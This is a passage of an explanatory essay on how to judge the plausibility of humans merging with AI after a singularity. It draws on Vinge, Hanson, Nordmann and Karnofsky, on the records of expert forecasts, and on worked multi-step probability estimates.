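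The Forecasting Research Institute found the same tendency in a tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were further off than the experts, despite their good record on other subjects. In 2026 the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress.

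At least one cautious group has avoided this error. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey of AI researchers, who had predicted dates for particular achievements, such as writing a high-school history essay. Their dates were too early for six achievements and too late for six, and only one outcome, a computer beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90 per cent range. But they were predicting specific tasks a few years ahead, which is much easier than predicting human-level AI.

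All these underestimates concern software, and most concern tasks whose answers a computer can check. A panel that was too cautious about mathematics may also be too cautious about AGI, which would be a reason to move its AGI dates earlier. But the underestimates are not a reason to expect brain implants sooner, because forecasts about brains that gave a date have mostly been too early.

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, because the main obstacle was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He still thought it more likely than not before 2100. His three decades end in 2040, 14 years from now. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures imply a roughly four in five chance that he will be right about 2040, but Scott Alexander's even chance of AGI by 2034 implies that he will probably be wrong.

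## How can the plausibility of such a scenario be judged?

In his 1993 paper, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to work out what would follow the creation of superhuman minds. If he was right that this future is unknowable, nobody can know before the singularity whether people will merge with AI after it. A forecaster therefore contradicts themselves if they claim both that the singularity will end prediction and that humans will live through it as hybrids.

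If a singularity is a limit to prediction, how much that weakens the forecast of merging depends on the order of events. If merging causes the singularity, or is the singularity, as in Kurzweil's version, it happens before the limit or at it. Ordinary evidence about technology then applies to the forecast of merging, and only the description of life afterwards is undermined. The problem is much worse for the version in which AI surpasses people first and they merge to keep up. In that version, what superhuman AI does in the meantime decides whether anybody gets to merge, and a strict limit to prediction would make that impossible to foresee.

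### How opaque is the wall?

Even in 1993, Vinge did not keep to a strict limit on prediction. Later in the same paper, he described a world after the singularity in which minds exchange thoughts at enormous speed and people can copy and merge pieces of the self. He thought immortal minds would have to keep growing, because a mind of fixed capacity would look like "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years.

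In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to criticise Vinge's idea of the singularity, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them, and two weeks of open discussion followed on an email list, as Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In response to the criticism, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". That July, Hanson (1998) had told another member of the list that prediction always gets harder the further ahead one looks, and that it is a much stronger claim to say that prediction fails at a special date.

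Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve an exchange in which Vinge said how he would bet, while calling it foolish. He thought a very sudden takeoff was most likely. The next most likely outcome was no singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. The amplification of human intelligence, which includes merging, came third, tied with a gentler scenario in which humanity and its machines become a kind of superorganism. This ranking is compatible with an event horizon beyond which people cannot predict the future, because it concerns how they would reach a singularity, not what they would find there. Ten years later, he told Orban in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that he was more on the side of the event horizon than most people, since a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing in the interview.

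Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, thought such comparisons were too quick. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, which amounts to a successful prediction about people with nets. Lice and cockroaches do well around humans without knowing what a human is. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds. But a cockroach's predictions work only as long as people ignore it, and nothing in its experience prepares it for insecticide. In the merger forecast, the superior minds take a close interest in the inferior ones.

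Another member, Michael Lorrey, argued that the wall would recede as people approached it, because improving minds can see further. Vinge agreed that a person who became more than human would regard it as a horizon. But he doubted that "us" would be the right word for whoever got there, and compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. So merging might let people see past the wall, if they are still the same people afterwards.

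### What would still hold afterwards?

The laws of physics would still apply after a singularity, so they can be used to make some predictions. Light needs about 57 thousandths of a second to travel from London to Sydney, which would feel like almost 16 hours to a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human. Such a mind would therefore have trouble acting as a single thinker if it were spread across the planet. Physical limits like this are a reliable way to rule out some futures, but they are almost no help in predicting whether humans would be part of the remaining ones.

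Competition provides a stronger basis for a forecast. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such an advantage that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first. If many rivals continued to exist after a singularity, those that copied themselves quickly and wasted few resources would become common, whatever they thought about. But this holds only while there are rivals. A single AI, or a single government with AI, could end the competition, and a forecast would then require knowing what the winner wanted.

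Some people judge the scenario by what humans want. They argue that humans will build the first superhuman systems, so the systems may pursue what their builders value, and most people value staying alive and in charge. This reasoning would be very useful if AI reliably did what its makers intended. When it doesn't, the builders' wishes are a poor guide to what will happen, and merging could also change those wishes.

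The most thorough attempt to describe such a world is Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em is an emulated human brain, or upload. Hanson assumes that engineers learn to run ems cheaply before anyone builds an equally capable AI of another kind, and then applies standard economics to the result. If running an em costs a dollar an hour and its work sells for five, anyone who makes another copy gains four dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until the wage falls nearly to a dollar. Hanson concludes that most ems would work for little more than the cost of their own computing, that most would be copies of a small number of very productive people, and that the economy would double about once a month. Ordinary humans would lose their jobs to ems and live on investments. If those investments grew as fast as the economy, they would multiply about 4,000 times in a year.

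*The Age of Em* shows that it is possible to make detailed, checkable predictions about a world after a singularity, but those predictions may still be wrong. Its argument about wages fails if a government licenses the copying of ems (emulated human brains), or if one owner controls all the computers. Hanson's assumption that ems will arrive before other human-level AI also looks less plausible now. In 2026 AI helps to design its successors, while the largest adult brain that anyone has fully mapped is a fruit fly's. If other AI can do the work, employers will have little reason to run ems. Creating an em, like any other upload, also wouldn't by itself merge a person with AI.

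### Four tests

People who write scenarios for governments and companies seldom claim to know how likely each one is. They want to know which scenarios are worth preparing for, so they mostly ask whether a scenario is coherent, whether known mechanisms could produce it, whether anything like it has happened before, and whether it could develop from present conditions.

The merger scenario is often inconsistent, because its supporters combine Kurzweil's smooth curve of technological progress with an intelligence explosion, which would make progress depart from that curve. A more modest version is consistent, but its supporters still have to explain what a person would add to an AI that could finish neuroscience in a few years.

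In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science at Darmstadt, distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that it doesn't contradict the laws of nature, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can actually build it. He complains that enthusiasts treat the two as the same. Uploading is probably physically possible, but we don't know whether anybody can build the machines for it. Nobody knows even roughly how a machine for writing facts into a living cortex would work.

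Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born in 2006 who share part of their skull, are a rare natural precedent. A bridge of tissue connects the regions of their brains that relay signals from the senses, and their family and doctors report that each girl can sense some of what the other sees and feels. So two brains can exchange far more than words. But the twins have separate characters and preferences, and most people would count them as two thinkers. Their brains also grew together from before birth, and Vinge thought this kind of early connection might matter. He wrote that putting a grid of receivers into a finished brain "certainly won't do it", and he suggested experiments on animal embryos, with the connection in place while the brain forms. Connecting brains as they form would not help anyone who is already an adult when superhuman AI arrives.

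The scenario lacks a clear reason for implants to spread from patients to healthy adults. Patients who can't speak have an excellent reason to accept an implant, but healthy adults can choose devices that need no surgery. Nordmann expected companies to perfect one such device, the data glove, long before an implant was of any use to a healthy buyer. An AI assistant on a phone is a far stronger alternative to an implant than a glove is.

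Another method is to list a scenario's assumptions and ask whether they are true. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* does this for Kurzweil and judges "The Merger" unlikely. It questions whether language models can lead to AGI when they still fabricate answers, whether a new technology will always be ready to continue exponential growth when an old one is exhausted, and whether intelligence is computable at all. The last objection is supposed to be the most serious, because nobody knows how to write down skills and common sense in a form that a computer can process. But it is weaker than it looks, because a neural network learns from examples and nobody has to write them down. A larger problem is that the article doesn't examine any assumptions about the brain. All three of the assumptions it questions are about AI, so Kurzweil could be right about them and still be wrong that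 anyone will merge with it.

A scenario that passes all four tests can still be improbable. Vinge admitted that his scenarios contradicted one another, and said that this was natural for scenarios. He was right, since several incompatible futures can all be worth examining, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

Adding detail to a scenario can make it easier to believe while making it less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although a suspension with an invasion can't be more likely than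 a suspension for any reason. The invasion made the story easier to believe by supplying a cause. The molecule-sized robots that climb through the capillaries in Kurzweil's scenario for the 2030s may make it easier to believe too, even though every extra detail is one more thing that has to come true.

### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann mainly objects to the habit of beginning a sentence with "if" and a technology that may never exist, then ending it by discussing the consequences as though they were on their way. His clearest example is about ageing. It is fair to say that *if* doctors could stop people from ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder, but some enthusiasts turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder. The same shift can happen in discussions of merging, when "If people can merge with AI, those who refuse will fall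 behind" soon becomes advice to get ready.

He found another example in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain-computer interfaces. Paralysed patients had gone from sending 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or five letters, a minute four years later. According to the minutes, a similar rate of progress might let them communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020. At eight bits a letter, as these figures imply, ordinary conversation at 140 words a minute comes to roughly 6,700 bits a minute. Patients would reach that speed in about 2013 if the rate multiplied by twenty every four years, but in about 2700 if it rose by 38 bits a minute every four years. Both fit the description "a similar rate of progress", and two measurements are not enough to show which kind of growth to expect.

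The outcome so far lies between what the workshop and Nordmann expected. The fastest implant users now communicate at about half the speed of conversation, so the workshop was too optimistic. Nordmann suggested that devices of this kind for healthy people were doomed from the start, on both economic and technical grounds. That was too pessimistic, or at least nobody has yet shown that he was right. He was more accurate in denying that any trend led from controlling a device by effort to communicating *thoughts*, since the implants that work well still read attempted movements.

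Nordmann also holds that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. He would begin with what he calls vision assessment, which means judging how credible a promise is and whether the technology would solve a problem that people acknowledge. He preferred to discuss deep brain stimulation, in which doctors already alter patients' movement and mood with implanted electrodes. This is good advice about priorities, but following it requires knowing which futures are incredible. Nordmann criticised Nick Bostrom's 2006 remark that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI "is making a big assumption". He saw it as an attempt to get from "nobody can rule it out" to "it is as likely as not", and he was right that the second does not follow from the first. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's figures now imply a chance of about 40 per cent for AGI by 2050, so Bostrom's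 remark looks sensible, and a careful critic's disbelief is weak evidence about what will happen over the next forty years.

### Who has to prove what?

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that people who call a forecast too wild usually have in mind a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, a startup's founder may have excellent reasons to think it will be the next Google, but there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any become Google. That rarity gives a starting probability, or prior. The burden of proof is the amount of evidence needed to get from the prior to the claim.

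Raising the probability of a claim from a prior of 1 in 1,000 to 20 per cent requires evidence about 250 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. From a prior of 10 per cent, a factor of 2¼ is enough. Most of the disagreement about the burden of proof is therefore about which prior to use.

For AI, Karnofsky draws on a report that deliberately ignores almost everything known about the technology. It develops an old puzzle about how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, if all one knows is that it has risen on every day so far. The simplest answer, due to Laplace, is that after *n* failures in a row the chance of success at the next attempt is 1/(*n* + 2). Researchers have been trying to build AGI since about 1956, which makes 70 yearly failures. The chance of at least one success in the next fifty years is then

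1 − 71/121 ≈ 41 per cent.

Laplace's rule is too generous here, because with *n* = 0 it gives AGI an even chance of arriving in the very first year. Suppose that the first year deserved only 1 chance in 300. The same method then gives

1 − 369/419 ≈ 12 per cent.

The report, which also considers the number of researchers and the amount of computing, gave central estimates of 13 per cent by 2060 and 20 per cent by 2100. Karnofsky's estimates for AI that can automate the work of advancing science and technology were higher, at about 50 per cent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He argues that the difference is small enough for ordinary evidence to justify. People have not been trying to build such AI for long, and a large share of all the effort ever made will come in the next few decades.

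Karnofsky's argument is persuasive for AI, even though three of the four lines of argument he summarises come from reports by his own organisation, as he acknowledges. It doesn't conflict with Thorstad, who places a heavy burden of proof on believers in the singularity, because Thorstad is addressing the stronger claim of runaway growth in intelligence. But it gives little support to forecasts of a merger. Karnofsky thinks transformative AI would probably lead to a world in which humans as we know them are no longer the main force. He groups digital people, misaligned AI and "something else" together, however, so he gives no starting point for estimating the likelihood of any one of them. Someone who forecasts a merger must also justify the neuroscience and, separately, the claim that people would want to merge.

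### Is it a religious story?

Some critics think the scenario's resemblance to religion is reason enough to doubt it. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) lists the philosophers Diane Proudfoot and Selmer Bringsjord among those who regard the singularity as a religious idea, and mentions the nickname "rapture of the nerds". In the scenario, as in religious prophecy, a great transformation comes within the lifetime of people now living, believers receive new bodies and escape death, and the dead may return. Eden distinguishes the singularity of AI, which writers mostly describe as a threat, from the singularity of enhanced humans, which they mostly describe as a deliverance. The comparison with religion therefore fits merging with AI better than it fits the singularity of AI.

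The usual reply is that an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists disliked the theory partly because it sounded like Genesis. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind, and after that Lemaître's religion hardly mattered. Eden adds that critics who call the singularity a cult make the subject look illegitimate without answering the arguments.

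The objection that belief in merging with AI is wishful thinking has some merit. If people believe in it because they long for it, the number of believers is weak evidence that it will happen. That is a reason to give less weight to testimony, especially enthusiasts' confidence that merging will work and that they will survive it. The objection doesn't affect measurements, such as the number of neurons an electrode can record, because they don't depend on what anyone hopes for.

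One can also expect accelerating change and superintelligence without expecting an apocalypse. According to Eden, the physicist Eric Chaisson expects both but sees no reason to think that the emergence of superintelligence will matter more than earlier increases in complexity. Sceptics also have their own habits of thought. During the 1998 discussion, Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which the singularity reveals itself to each expert in the terms of that expert's profession. The economist is sure that it will keep to a knowable pace like every other revolution, the student of memes sees only another apocalypse, and the parody ends with the experts still debating.

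### Multiplying the steps

None of this gives a probability, but a forecaster can calculate one by dividing the scenario into steps, estimating the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. The two columns of figures below illustrate a hopeful and a doubtful view and are not estimates.

| Step, if the earlier steps have happened | Hopeful | Doubtful | Hopeful ÷ doubtful |
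|---|---|---|---|
| A singularity happens by 2076 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Humans survive it and still have a choice | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Some form of merging works | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| Many people choose it | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| The result counts as human survival | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| **All five** | **24%** | **0.3%** | **about 80** |

The hopeful forecaster gives the scenario a 24 per cent chance and the doubtful one about 0.3 per cent, though they don't disagree wildly about any single step. The final column shows what the hopeful estimate would become if that forecaster accepted the doubtful figure for one step only. It would fall to 6 per cent with the doubtful figure for the singularity, but only to 17 per cent with the one for humans surviving and still having a choice. The disagreement is mostly about whether a singularity will come, whether merging will work and whether people will want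 it, so evidence on those three questions is the most useful.

Forecasters have more data on the singularity than on any other step, yet reasonable estimates of its probability still range from about 10 to 75 per cent. No observation would settle the last step, which is whether an upload is the person it came from. A forecast of only what people will do can leave that step out, which raises the results to 30 and 0.6 per cent.

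### Why multiplying can mislead

The steps are not independent. Suppose there are two kinds of world, and nobody knows which one we live in. In the easy world every step has a probability of 0.8, and in the hard world every step has a probability of 0.2. A forecaster who averages each step separately gets 0.5 five times over, and

0.5⁵ ≈ 3 per cent.

But the chance of all five steps is 33 per cent in the easy world and almost zero in the hard one, so the correct estimate is about 16 per cent. Forecasters can avoid the error by assuming at each step that the earlier ones have happened, and asking what kind of world that implies.

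Judging this scenario is difficult, partly because a singularity could make some of the later steps more likely and others less likely. Very capable AI makes it more likely that somebody will solve the neuroscience, but perhaps less likely that humans will still have a choice. A single probability for "merging works" also hides the effect of timing. A singularity in 2040 would leave 36 years to develop an interface before 2076, while one in 2072 would leave four.

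A chain also counts only one route. People might merge with AI without any singularity, through decades of ordinary medical progress. The doubtful view gives worlds without a singularity a probability of 0.8. If merging had a 2 per cent chance in those worlds, this route would add 1.6 percentage points, five times the probability of the whole chain. The smaller the result of a chain, the more likely it is that the forecaster has left out something larger. Forecasters can also leave out routes within a single step. If a brain interface, gradual replacement and uploading each had an independent 30 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one would work would be 66 per cent.

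Finally, splitting a forecast into enough steps can make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with a 90 per cent chance each give a combined probability of 35 per cent, and twenty give 12 per cent. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. One result can't prove that 2 per cent was wrong, but Silver later described his treatment of Trump as a mistake. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so an even chance at the fifth is too low. Forecasters are also reluctant to assign 97 per cent to a nearly certain step, and these underestimates compound over a long chain.

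These errors mostly make a chain's result too low, while a vivid story makes the same events seem too likely. It is probably better to estimate the probability both ways and ask why the answers differ than to trust either one. Karnofsky's own chain has only three steps, so a reader can easily see which one to dispute. He gives a two-in-three chance of transformative AI this century, at least a one-in-two chance that humans then cease to be the main force in the world, and at least a one-in-two chance that whatever replaces them can found a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplied together, these give a chance of at least one in six.

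### When is a small chance worth studying?

In a typical year, two or three of every thousand American homes have a fire, and most owners think that chance is worth insuring against. The doubtful forecaster's 0.3 per cent is about the same. The argument is that if a merger would change the lives of everyone on earth, a chance of that size justifies some research, and people can support that research without believing in the scenario.

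The value of the research depends on more than the chance and the stakes, though. It also depends on whether the research would change anything. Suppose that good preparation would save one person in a thousand from a disastrous merger, if mergers happened. With eight billion people, the expected benefit is

0.003 × 0.001 × 8 billion = 24,000 people

on the doubtful view, and about 1.9 million on the hopeful one. Either would pay for a good many researchers. But the one in a thousand is invented. If nobody today can say anything useful about an interface that engineers will design in 2060 with the help of superhuman AI, the true figure may be close to zero, and it would be better to wait until the designs exist.

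Nobody knows whether a low estimate of the chance of merging with AI should be 0.3 per cent or a tenth of that, whereas insurers know how often houses burn. When probabilities are this low, the stakes can dominate the calculation, so a large enough imagined disaster or paradise can make a negligible chance look important. There is no end to such scenarios, and the same researchers have to divide their time between them, the merger and likelier dangers from AI, some of which would leave no one alive to merge.

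A small chance that the scenario is true is a better reason to study it than to act on it. A few people can study brain interfaces at little cost and stop if the prospects get worse. Healthy people who have electrodes implanted in their brains, or governments that relax AI rules because they expect a merger to protect everybody, would be relying on the scenario being true. Some of the research would be useful even if the scenario is false, because patients already need to know who will maintain their implants if the manufacturer goes out of business, and what a company is allowed to do with a device that can send signals into the brain.
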